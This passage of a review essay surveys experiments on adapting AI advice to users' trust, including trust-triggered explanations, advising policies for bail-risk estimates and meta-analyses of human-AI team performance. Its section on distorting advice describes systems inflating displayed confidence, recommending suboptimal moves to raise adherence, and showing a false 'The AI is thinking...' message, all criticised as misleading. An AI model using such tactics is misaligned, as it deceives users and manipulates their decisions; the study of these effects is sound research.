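Srinivasan and Thomason chose the extreme-trust rule. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated assistant. In the first study, over-reliance was highest at trust ratings of 9 and 10, and under-reliance was highest below 5, so they set the triggers there.

They tested the interventions in three settings, with new participants in each condition.

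| Setting | People per condition | Right without help | Assistant right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, accurate confidence figures | 30 graduates | 67% | 71% |
| Science questions, inflated confidence figures | 30 graduates | 67% | 64% |
| Medical diagnosis, accurate confidence figures | 20 doctors | 74% | 71% |

When a person's trust was 4 or lower, the assistant added a supporting explanation of three or four sentences in favor of its answer. When trust was 9 or 10, it added a counter-explanation that gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both kinds in advance for every possible answer, so a person who doubted a wrong answer read an argument for it.

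The main results cover only decisions in which trust was in the triggering range and the person's first answer differed from the assistant's. Total inappropriate reliance is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate.

| | Supporting explanations, trust below 5 | Counter-explanations, trust above 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 13–31% lower | |
| Over-reliance | | 10–23% lower |
| Total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
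| Accuracy of final decisions | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

The ranges are across the three settings. All the results for counter-explanations and most of those for supporting explanations were statistically significant.

Supporting explanations brought the largest improvements with the overconfident assistant. That assistant was right slightly less often than its users, so people who distrusted it had some reason to, and simply following it more would not have helped much. If its errors were independent of theirs, it was right in only about 47% of their disagreements. The explanations seem to have helped people tell good advice from bad, as well as making them more willing to accept advice.

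Part of the effect may also come from waiting. People who saw a supporting explanation could not give their final answer for 15 seconds.

#### Showing the same explanations to everyone

Other participants saw the explanations on every problem, regardless of their trust. Supporting explanations shown every time made the doctors less accurate. On science questions with accurate confidence figures, they increased under-reliance among people with low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who read an explanation every time see many misleading ones and stop believing the explanations. In the other two settings, constant explanations helped people with low trust but not people overall, which the researchers attribute to over-reliance at other trust levels.

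Constant counter-explanations also helped less than occasional ones. With the overconfident assistant, people with high trust did worse when they saw counter-explanations every time than when they saw none, perhaps because they had stopped reading them closely.

These results favor occasional explanations, but they don't show that trust is the right signal for deciding when to give them. People in the adaptive groups saw fewer explanations, and saw them at times chosen according to their trust. A comparison group that saw the same number at random moments, as in Fukuchi and Yamada's study, would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of number.

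#### Combining the two, and slowing people down

In another experiment, the assistant gave the same person supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. The researchers tested this on diagnosis and on science questions, both with accurate confidence figures. In both tasks, the combination led to the highest accuracy and the lowest total inappropriate reliance, better than either kind of explanation alone. The two kinds of explanation did not seem to interfere with each other.

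Explanations can be wrong, so the researchers also tried pauses that added no information. On science questions, people with high trust had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the assistant's answer before giving their own. Their accuracy rose and their total inappropriate reliance fell. The pause is a **cognitive forcing function**, a feature that pushes people to think before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such features reduce over-reliance, but *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that they often make a system less pleasant to use.

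For people with low trust, the assistant displayed "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before it gave its answer. The message did not reduce errors or improve accuracy. It was also false, which is a separate problem, because the assistant did no extra reasoning during the delay. The pause at high trust may have helped because people could already see an answer to question, whereas the thinking message appeared before they had anything to consider. The message also gave people no new reason to change their minds about the assistant.

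#### A real language model

The final experiment replaced the simulated assistant with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. For each science question, the software generated ten chains of reasoning and gave the most common answer, using the share of chains that reached it as the confidence figure. If the user's trust was low, it also showed one of the chains that supported the answer. If trust was high, it showed a chain that led to the other answer, if there was one.

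| | No intervention | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Total inappropriate reliance, trust below 5 or above 8 | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Under-reliance, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Each condition had 30 people, and the paper reports no significance test for these differences. When all ten chains agree, a trusting person gets no counter-explanation, which is sensible because the model is more likely to be right. However, the person also gets no warning when all ten chains make the same mistake.

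The gain over a whole session would be smaller than the gains in the table, because these figures appear to cover only questions on which the person and the model initially disagreed. If they disagreed on 40% of questions and trust was extreme in half of those cases, a 9.4-point gain in the extreme-trust cases would add only about two points to overall accuracy.

### Why the gains may be smaller than they look

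The comparisons at low and high trust have a statistical problem because the intervention can change people's trust, and therefore who counts as having low or high trust. For example, suppose ten people who see no counter-explanations report a trust of 9. Five are careful and accept 20% of wrong advice, and five are credulous and accept 60%, so the average is 40%. Now suppose counter-explanations lead the credulous five to lower their rating to 7, but nobody's decisions change. Only the careful five still count as having high trust, so over-reliance in the high-trust group falls from 40% to 20%.

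Comparisons across all disagreements, whatever the person's trust, avoid this problem because they keep the randomly assigned groups whole. In these comparisons, people with adaptive explanations still did better in almost every case, but by less. Srinivasan and Thomason didn't test these differences for significance, reasoning that the assistant behaves identically when trust is in the middle range.

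The researchers averaged each person's results first, keeping only people with at least three relevant decisions. This left most conditions with fewer than ten people for measuring over-reliance or under-reliance and fewer than five for total inappropriate reliance. The trends were similar, but percentages based on so few people are imprecise.

Two features of the setup would be hard to reproduce outside a study. People rated their trust after every problem, and the researchers could not infer it from the interaction accurately enough to replace the ratings. People also learned the correct answer every time. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that without this feedback, a rating would be a poor indication of whether a person's trust is justified.

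The researchers acknowledge a more basic weakness in the rule. High trust in a very accurate assistant isn't a mistake, and questioning that trust can do harm. The next table compares two assistants for a person who is right 67% of the time on two-choice questions and whose errors are independent of the assistant's. It assumes that counter-explanations lower her acceptance of wrong advice by 14 points, as in the Llama test, and her acceptance of right advice by 5 points, which is an invented figure.

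| Per 1,000 questions | Assistant right 71% of the time | Assistant right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the assistant is wrong | 194 | 34 |
| Errors that counter-explanations prevent | 27 | 5 |
| Disagreements in which the assistant is right | 234 | 314 |
| Errors that counter-explanations cause | 12 | 16 |
| Net change in right answers | +15 | −11 |

The same counter-explanations help with the weaker assistant but hurt with the stronger one. An extreme-trust rule that worked well with one model could therefore become harmful after an upgrade, especially if the upgrade led more people to rate their trust at 9 or 10.

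One remedy is to use the assistant's low confidence as the trigger. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier work in which an AI explained alternative answers only when its confidence fell below a threshold. In the settings with accurate confidence figures, the simulated assistant was wrong 45% of the time when it showed 55% confidence and 5% of the time when it showed 95%. Counter-explanations at low confidence would therefore cover most of the errors without any trust rating. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest combining trust with the confidence of both the assistant and the user, but they did not compare their rule with one that used confidence alone. A confidence-only rule needs accurate confidence figures, so it would fail with the overconfident assistant.

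### Warnings and friction in chat assistants

In conversation, the system rarely has a measured success rate for the question at hand. The chatbot in *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) tries to estimate one. At each step, it scores the person's trust and its own trustworthiness from 0 to 1. It treats a gap above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, as too much or too little trust. The trust score depends mostly on whether the person accepted the last answer and less on their ratings.

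Fifteen people used the system for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 logged steps. Without their knowledge, a human operator planted flaws in some answers and scored the system's side by hand. When the software detected too much trust, it displayed "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." When shown alone, this warning left the trust score unchanged in 21 of 26 steps.

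The operator tried correcting the answer in six cases of too much trust, and each time this narrowed the gap between the person's trust score and the system's score. Each correction raised the system's score by design, and the person's trust score also rose in three cases, so the corrections mostly worked by making the system deserve more trust.

The study also exposed problems with detection. The system's score started at 0.925, the language model's result on a general knowledge test, so every session began with a diagnosis of too little trust. After planting a flaw, the operator lowered the system's score before the person could see the flawed answer, which made some people look too trusting for one step. Ding and colleagues conclude that the system should compare the evidence behind the two scores, because a single number for each leaves out too much. They designed the study to test the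 software and make no claim about what causes people's trust to change.

The chatbot's warning may have failed because it was too general. A reminder that the system can make mistakes applies equally to every answer and doesn't tell the person which part to check. The warning in the drone study, "This choice might not be a good idea", appeared at the moment of a specific decision and pointed to another option. The two studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a plausible explanation.

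Other designers make a chatbot harder to use for everyone. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared six such obstacles with an ordinary chatbot and with writing without a chatbot. The obstacles included a minimum prompt length, a screen that hid the answer after 15 seconds, and a chatbot that replied only with questions. Twenty-four people wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words in each condition.

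Writing with any of the six obstacles increased workload and took longer than writing with the ordinary chatbot, which took 3.15 minutes per paragraph on average. On average, writing with the obstacles also took longer than writing without AI. The minimum prompt length more than doubled the time. Every obstacle made people feel more ownership of their text, and most helped them remember what they had written. Some people worked around the obstacles. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier answers back in to reach the required length.

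The study did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers, so it can't show that the obstacles reduce over-reliance. It does show how much of a burden they are when they appear on every turn, which is a reason to save them for when they are needed. Constant cues can be a similar burden. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that monitoring them can add to a person's workload.

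Detecting when a user trusts a chatbot too much or too little during a chat is still an unsolved problem. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that people who over-relied on a chatbot tended to copy and paste more, and to move between the task and the chat in distinctive patterns. The study proposes using these signs to trigger timely interventions. But copying a correct answer is efficient, so unless the chatbot is often mistaken, interrupting every paste would mostly annoy people who had done nothing wrong.

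Interventions that help people tell right answers from wrong ones do less harm when badly timed than interventions that raise trust in both. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites earlier research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources made people more likely to follow the correct ones and less likely to follow the incorrect ones. An unneeded link does little harm to someone whose trust is already justified.

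## Deciding when to show AI advice

An assistant can also adapt to its user by withholding advice. An **advising policy** is a rule for when to show a person the AI's advice. It can use a model of the person's trust, a model of their reliance, which predicts whether they will follow the advice in a given case, and a model of their errors, which predicts whether they need it.

Suppose that she switches to the system's answer in a fraction f of the cases where the two disagree, whether or not the system is right. Then

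Change in her accuracy = f × (system's accuracy − her own accuracy)

The person in the earlier example is right 80% of the time on cases of kind A and 60% on kind B, and the system is right 70% of the time on both. If f is 50%, advice lowers her accuracy by 5 points on A and raises it by 5 on B. If f is 90%, both changes are 9 points. Her errors determine whether advice helps, while her reliance, f, changes only the size of the effect. An estimate of trust is useful here only because it helps to predict f. Reliance can still change the decision if each message takes time, because a gain of 9 points may justify an interruption when a gain of 5 doesn't.

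The formula fails if she can tell good advice from bad. Suppose she follows correct advice 60% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, and her errors are independent of the system's. Advice then raises her accuracy by 3.6 points even on A (0.6 × 14% − 0.2 × 24%), so hiding it would make her less accurate.

### Advising after the person has made a prediction

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, used a model of errors to decide when to show advice. Participants first estimated how likely a criminal defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. From the case, the participant's estimate and the estimate of a separate risk-assessment algorithm, the policy then predicted whether the algorithm was likely to be closer to the truth. If so, the participant saw the algorithm's estimate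 and could revise their own; otherwise, their first estimate stood.

To train the policy, the researchers used 6,250 estimates about 500 defendants, which 250 people had made without help. They labeled an estimate "advise" if the algorithm's estimate had been closer to the outcome, as it was for 33.3% of them. They then expanded the data to 81,058 examples by copying cases with slightly changed ages and simulating more human estimates. The policy is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. The training data did not include whether people follow advice.

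The researchers randomly assigned 1,096 online participants to five conditions. Each participant made predictions about 50 defendants, for a total of 54,800.

| Condition | When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Quadratic score | Adopted it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Never | 0.719 | |
| Constant advice | After every first estimate | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| Random advice | At random, with a 30% chance | 0.755 | 68.3% |
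| Learned policy | When the policy expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Perfect policy | Exactly when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, so an estimate of 40% for someone who later violates the release terms scores 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The learned policy's advantage over constant advice was small but statistically significant. Random advice scored lower than constant advice, so the learned policy's gain came from choosing the right cases and not just from giving less advice. The algorithm alone scored 0.801.

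About three in ten defendants violated their terms, so answering "30%" every time would have scored roughly 0.78 to 0.79, as well as people did with the learned policy. Violations are hard to predict, and much of the benefit of the advice may have come from moving people away from extreme guesses.

The policy showed advice in 37% of cases. The algorithm was closer to the truth than the person in about two-thirds of these, and in about a fifth of the cases where the policy showed no advice. A person who took the lack of advice as approval of their own answer would therefore often have been wrong.

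Good timing explains little of the gap between the 73.5% and 30.5% acceptance rates, since people who saw advice at random moments accepted it 68.3% of the time. Within that group, those who happened to see less advice followed it more (correlation −0.23), which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. The framing also differed, because only the groups with occasional advice had an "algorithmic assistant" whose suggestion they could accept or edit. The researchers say their design can't separate these causes. If a trust-adaptive system inferred trust from acceptance, its estimate of trust in the algorithm could more than double even though the algorithm stayed the same.

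Occasional advice may also preserve more of people's own judgment. People without advice estimated the risk as zero 10.5% of the time, and those estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. The algorithm never estimated zero. People who always saw advice estimated zero about 2% of the time, compared with 11% under the learned policy.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Noti and Chen also counted errors, treating any estimate above 30% as a prediction of high risk. Compared with constant advice, the learned policy led people to miss more of the defendants who went on to violate their terms (a false-negative rate of 51.4%, against 41.8%) but to flag fewer of those who did not (a false-positive rate of 22.9%, against 38.0%). The table applies these rates to 1,000 defendants, assuming that 300 would violate their terms.

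| | No advice | Constant advice | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged as high risk | 368 | 266 | 160 |
| Violations missed | 109 | 125 | 154 |

Compared with constant advice, the learned policy leads to 106 fewer false alarms and 29 more missed violations. It is the better choice only if missing a violation is less than about 3.7 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. A court might accept that trade, since a wrongly flagged person may sit in jail until trial and a violation may be only a missed hearing. But a violation can also be a new crime, and the data don't distinguish the two. The training labels recorded only which estimate was closer, so the policy's designers never weighed the two errors against each other.

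Part of the tradeoff comes from the cutoff. In the table, people flag 306 defendants with the learned policy and 441 with constant advice, so a lower cutoff would catch more violations but also cause more false alarms. The perfect policy, which was given the outcomes, reduced both kinds of error compared with constant advice.

The effects also differed by race. The learned policy lowered the false-positive rate from 45.6% to 31.9% for Black defendants and from 29.7% to 13.2% for white defendants. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 15.9 to 18.7 points, though this change was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The gap in false negatives narrowed.

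The participants were online workers, and their decisions did not affect whether anyone was released. The data also cover only defendants whom judges had released, so they can't show how well either the algorithm or the policy would perform on defendants whom judges had detained.

### Learning which support suits each person

Noti and Chen's policy applies the same rule to everyone. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a person and learns which form of support leads her to make the fewest errors. Modiste uses a **contextual bandit**, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses an option to suit the current case and gets feedback only on that option. It must therefore balance trying other options against repeating the ones that have worked.

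The more successful of its two versions works like this:

1. When a question arrives, the software finds the eight most similar questions that the person has already answered.
2. For each form of support, it calculates her error rate on the questions among those eight where she had that support.
3. It shows the support with the lowest error rate. For the first 25 questions, and in 10% of choices after that, it picks at random.
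4. She answers and learns whether she and the support were right, and the software stores the result.

Suppose a user got one of five similar questions wrong when she saw an AI's answer, and two of three wrong when she didn't. Her error rate is 20% with the AI's answer and 67% without it, so the software shows the answer.

Modiste doesn't model trust, reliance and error separately. It measures only their combined effect, so the data don't show whether a form of support failed because the user ignored good advice or followed bad advice.

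Eighty people tested Modiste. Thirty of them identified animals in 100 images, most of which were blurred. Each image came with no help, a simulated model's prediction or other people's votes. The model was reliable only for deer and cats, and the votes only for horses and frogs. Over the last ten images, people using this version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors than people in every other condition (p < 0.001).

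However, each condition had only five people. The best support for each animal was the same for everyone by design, so a fixed rule written for the task could have done as well. The experiment shows that the software can learn the structure of a task within 100 answers, but it provides less evidence about personal differences.

The other 50 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions, with or without seeing answers from a 2022 OpenAI language model. The model was right on about 90% of the questions in biology, computer science and foreign policy, but only 29% in elementary mathematics, where the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy. People with Modiste did better than people working alone (p < 0.01) but no better than people who always saw the model's answers. This may be because everyone got feedback after every question, so people could learn where the model was weak and had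 less need for software to hide its answers there. One participant wrote that they noticed the AI did poorly in mathematics, checked its work there and relied on it heavily for everything else.

A deeper objection is that Modiste treats a person's error rate with a given support on a given kind of question as fixed, although her use of the support can change with her trust. Suppose that she ignores the AI's correct biology answers early on because she has just seen it fail at mathematics. Modiste records that the AI doesn't help her with biology and stops showing its answers there. Her trust may recover later, but Modiste shows a rejected support only when it chooses at random. With two options, that happens on about two of the 35 questions left after the first 25.

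The problem may be minor in a half-hour session, which is all the study covered. Over months, the software would need to give recent answers more weight or include an estimate of trust in its description of the case. It would also have to account for how showing advice now can change the way the user treats advice later. A POMDP can represent this effect, but this kind of bandit does not model it.

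### Modeling whether advice will be followed

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) model reliance directly in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*. They are a different group from the one behind the table-clearing planner. In their model, a person makes a series of decisions, and at each step the machine either recommends an action or defers to her. If it defers, she acts as she usually would. She takes a recommended action with probability θ, her **adherence level**, which can differ between situations and between recommendations. If she rejects it, she chooses among the other actions in her usual proportions.

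In this model, a recommendation makes an action more likely only if θ is higher than the chance she would have taken it anyway. If she would choose the best action 95% of the time without advice and θ is 90%, recommending that action lowers the chance she takes it to 90%. It is odd to assume that an expert becomes less likely to act on her own opinion when the system agrees with her, but the assumption does make the system stay silent when she is already doing well.

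The model can also subtract a fixed penalty β for every piece of advice. The best policy then gives advice only when advising from that point on would gain at least β more than giving none for the rest of the session. A person who doesn't know what penalty to choose can instead set a limit, such as three pieces of advice per session.

One of the paper's algorithms learns θ by first assuming that the person always follows advice, then lowering the estimate as she declines it. The researchers prove that the number of sessions the algorithm needs grows with the square of the session's length, whereas it grows with the cube for a comparable general-purpose method.

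Researchers tested the algorithms on simulated players, including in a version of Flappy Bird in which a bird collects stars and avoids walls. One player chased stars, and the machine advised it mostly in the parts of the map with walls. The other avoided walls, and the machine advised it mostly in the parts with many stars. Each player followed advice to make the riskiest move 70% of the time and all other advice 90% of the time, and these rates stayed the same throughout the game.

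Real people's adherence probably isn't fixed like this. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people adopted occasional advice more than twice as often as constant advice. A machine that estimated θ while advising at every step could therefore underestimate adherence to occasional advice and stay silent too often. Adherence may also depend on who starts the exchange, as it seemed to in Giacchetta and colleagues' email task, so a policy that decides when to offer advice may change the adherence it estimates.

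### Learning support policies from recorded sessions

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) plan over a whole series of decisions without modeling adherence separately. They use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded sessions before deployment, so the system doesn't experiment on its users while they work.

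Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as someone who wants to become more flexible. For each question, the system could offer:

- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a recommendation and explanation if the participant clicked to see them

The system describes each situation with five facts: which concept the question tests, whether the AI is right, how well the person has done on that concept so far, how much she knew at the start, and her "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Four concepts and two values for each of the other facts give 64 possible states, none of which includes the person's trust in the AI.

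The reward for each decision is

Reward = (1 − λ) × (right answer now) + λ × (right answer later, without help)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much learning counts compared with immediate accuracy. To collect data, the researchers gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of support on 24 questions each. The Q-learning algorithm then estimated the long-run value of each kind of support in each state, and the policy picks the kind with the highest value. The dataset is small for this purpose, with about 3,400 decisions, or an average of 13 for each combination of state and support.

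In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, policies trained for accuracy led to significantly more right answers than the other kinds of support. Policies trained for learning taught people significantly more than the accuracy policies only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. These people also rarely asked for help when they had to click for it, which is a reason not to show advice only on request.

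The accuracy result has a serious weakness because the policy's inputs included whether the AI was right on each question, taken from the answer key, so it could learn to withhold wrong recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A deployed system could only estimate its own reliability, so their figures are closer to those of Noti and Chen's perfect policy than to those of the learned one.

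### From timing advice to distorting it

When a system chooses when to show advice in order to improve results, the same goal could lead it to change the advice too. Withholding advice is the mildest step, because any advice the person sees is still the system's actual estimate. Noti and Chen deliberately preserved this property by training the risk algorithm separately from the advising policy. The algorithm was trained only to predict accurately, so it could not learn to skew its predictions to influence people.

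Before giving the algorithm's figure, the message told people that their prediction was "likely to have high error". This slightly overstated the policy's estimate, which was only that the algorithm was probably closer to the truth, perhaps by ten points. The wording may have encouraged people to accept the advice, although acceptance was nearly as high with neutral wording in the random condition.

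Modeling adherence can also change the recommendation itself. Chen, Li and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, which found that the best advice for someone who often ignores advice can differ from the best decision. Suppose a bold move is worth 3 points, a modest one is worth 2.5, and the person scores nothing if she declines the advice. If she follows bold advice 70% of the time and modest advice 90% of the time, recommending the bold move earns 2.1 points on average and recommending the modest one earns 2.25. The machine should recommend the modest move to earn the most points, but that would mislead a person who asked it for the best move.

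Inflated confidence is more clearly a distortion. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), people judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic and whether someone's income was high. They answered on a sliding scale that also showed how sure they were, saw advice that was right about 80% of the time, and could then adjust their answer.

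They adjusted it in only about half of the cases. The researchers therefore built a model of reliance in two stages: one neural network predicts whether a person will change her answer, and another predicts by how much. They used it to find the displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate:

Displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α · L + β)))

Here L is the logarithm of the odds that the advice is right, according to the system's real confidence. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is honest. A larger α exaggerates strong confidence more than weak confidence, and β raises the minimum. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1 the display changes as follows, while the recommended answer stays the same:

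| Real confidence | Displayed confidence |
|---|---|
| 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 95% | 98% |

Vodrahalli and colleagues report that inflated confidence improved people's final answers across the four tasks. This is probably because the advice was right 80% of the time, while in the data behind the model people were right 64% to 73% of the time before they saw it and 74% to 77% afterwards, so anything that pushed them toward the advice would help. The same push would do harm wherever the person is better than the system, as on cases of kind A.

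The researchers agree that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. It also depends on users not finding out that the confidence figures can be misleading. Participants in the sessions that supplied the data got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't learn how often a given level of confidence was justified. People who did learn this might discount every later figure, including the accurate ones. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) treats miscalibrated confidence as a hazard and examines whether people can notice it, on the grounds that accurate confidence helps people calibrate their trust.

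Designers could seek the same gain with an honest display. Participants knew the advice was right about 80% of the time, but without feedback they had little way to know that they themselves were right less often. Showing people how their accuracy compares with the system's on similar questions would give them a true reason to follow its advice, and to ignore it where they do better.

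## What the experiments show about team results

In most experiments, teams did better with the trust-adaptive system than with the comparison system. But the gain may not come from adapting to trust, because the comparison system was often weak or differed from the adaptive one in several ways at once. The gain can be attributed to trust adaptation only if the system passes three tests.

1. **It beats a good fixed policy.** Otherwise the designers could drop the trust estimate and treat everyone alike.
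2. **It beats the same interventions at random times.** People may respond well to an occasional explanation just because it is occasional. A group that gets as many explanations at random moments shows how much the timing matters.
3. **It beats the better of the person and the system alone.** An assistant can improve on what people do unaided while the team still does worse than the assistant would by itself.

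The third test matters less where law or ethics require a person to decide. A court may want a judge to decide even if an algorithm predicts better.

### The experiments compared

The table lists the main experiments in which a system adapted to a person's trust or to a related estimate.

| Experiment | Task | People | Signal | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Clearing a table | 201 online, 20 with a real robot | Estimated trust | Planner that ignored trust | Higher reward in both (p = 0.006 and 0.004) |
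| Sheng and colleagues | Choosing a car's route | 22 | Modeled trust | Route from a planner that ignored trust | Higher reward, fewer takeovers |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | Clearing shelves | 18 | Estimated trust | Robot that never asked for help | Median score of 84 against 69 |
| Lee and colleagues | Filling shopping lists | 28, four later removed | Estimated beliefs about ability | Robot with no model of abilities | Higher reward in the last three rounds |
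| Akash and colleagues | Searching buildings | 100 and 97 | Estimated trust and workload | Fixed high or medium transparency | Faster but worse decisions than fixed high |
| Okamura and Yamada | Inspecting a road by drone | 116 | Trust inferred from choices | No cue | Accuracy not significantly different |
| Fukuchi and Yamada | Reading distorted characters | 52 and 151 | Predicted reliance | Cues at random moments | Better choices about using the AI when cues were rare |
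| Srinivasan and Thomason | Science questions, diagnosis | 20 or 30 per condition | Reported trust | No explanations, constant explanations | Accuracy 8–20% higher when trust was extreme |
| Noti and Chen | Predicting defendants' behavior | 1,096 | The person's own estimate | Constant advice, random advice | Score of 0.781 against 0.770 and 0.755 |

None of them passes all three tests. "Not shown" means that the available comparisons don't settle the matter.

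| Experiment | Beats a good fixed policy | Beats random timing | Beats the better member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a table | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Choosing a car's route | Not tested | Not tested | Probably not |
| Clearing shelves | Partly | Not tested | Not shown |
| Filling shopping lists | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, by design |
| Searching buildings | No | Not tested | Not tested |
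| Inspecting a road | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Reading distorted characters | Not shown | Partly | Not shown |
| Science questions, diagnosis | Partly | Not tested | Not shown |
| Predicting defendants' behavior | Yes | Yes | No |

The experiment that passes two tests, by Noti and Chen, didn't use trust. Its policy used the person's first estimate of the risk to predict whether the algorithm would do better than the person.

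The shelf-clearing robot gets a "partly" on the first test because never asking for help is only one sensible fixed policy, and another is to ask on every hard pickup. If half of the 40 pickups were hard, as the averages from the fitted model imply, asking on every hard one would score about 76 points, compared with 69 for the robot that never asked. The trust-aware robot scored 84, well above both but also higher than the fitted model can account for.

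Some experiments could not have passed the third test. The table-clearing robot didn't drop anything, so it would have earned all 8 available points on its own, and a person could only lower the score by stepping in. In the shopping task, each partner was unable to pick up one of the items, so any team that completed a list with both items would beat either member alone, even with the non-adaptive robot.

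In the drone experiment, people who inspected the road by hand during the storm were right about 86% of the time. The best group, which received the text message, was right 72% of the time overall because its members still used the drone for more than a third of inspections.

Srinivasan and Thomason's results are more encouraging. On science questions with accurate confidence figures and no added explanations, people gave the right final answer in 61.9% of the cases where they had first disagreed with the assistant. The error rates imply that the assistant was right in about 56% of those cases, so people who always followed it would have scored two or three percentage points lower over all the questions. The adaptive explanations probably widened the teams' lead over the assistant, though the researchers didn't compare teams with the assistant alone. The doctors were right about 74% of the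 time on their own, compared with about 71% for the assistant. After advice, they were right about 75% of the time, an improvement of only about a point.

Noti and Chen conclude that people with their learned policy performed on a par with the algorithm, because each did better on one of the two scores. The algorithm did better on the quadratic score (0.801 against 0.781), and people did better on the linear score, which is 1 minus the error (0.622 against about 0.60). But the linear score rewards extreme guesses. About three in ten defendants violated their terms, so someone who answered "0%" every time would score about 0.70, more than any group in the experiment. The quadratic score is the better guide, and it shows the team doing worse than the algorithm. The group with perfectly timed advice had a quadratic score of 0.825, so better timing could in principle make a team perform better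 than either the person or the algorithm alone.

### How human-AI teams do in general

Teams in other research have had the same trouble with the third test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and used AI agents to search for the studies, read them and extract the numbers.

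Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value means that the team did worse.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 from 106 experiments | 1,955 from 420 papers |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better member alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible. The second has its own weaknesses, though. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, come from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each step of the automated process. They also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so most of the systems in the table of experiments fall outside the analysis's scope.

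The 2024 analysis found that the result depends heavily on who is better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
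| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

This limits what a trust-adaptive system can achieve by raising trust. If it persuaded people to accept every verdict on the hotel reviews, accuracy would rise from 69% to 73%, the AI's accuracy on its own. To get past 73%, people would have to accept the right verdicts and reject the wrong ones, and a system that only raises or lowers reliance for all cases can't bring that about.

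The evidence on explanations, the main tool of several adaptive assistants, is mixed. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to team performance. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Dividing a task into parts for the person and the AI was associated with better results relative to the better of the two working alone (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing these patterns in future experiments, since the studies differ in many other ways.

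### When trust, reliance and performance diverge

Reported trust, reliance and task performance are separate outcomes, and a system can change one without changing another. With the table-clearing robot, people stepped in less and the team scored higher, but average reported trust didn't differ significantly. In the drone experiment, the text message nearly tripled the share of inspections people did by hand in the storm, but accuracy didn't differ significantly among the groups.

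Calibrating trust isn't enough by itself to improve decisions made with AI, according to an earlier finding cited in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using language-model agents as daily assistants. Studies reviewed in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) found that more accurate confidence figures don't reliably help either. One explanation, which the review credits to Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, is that the person may know something the AI doesn't.

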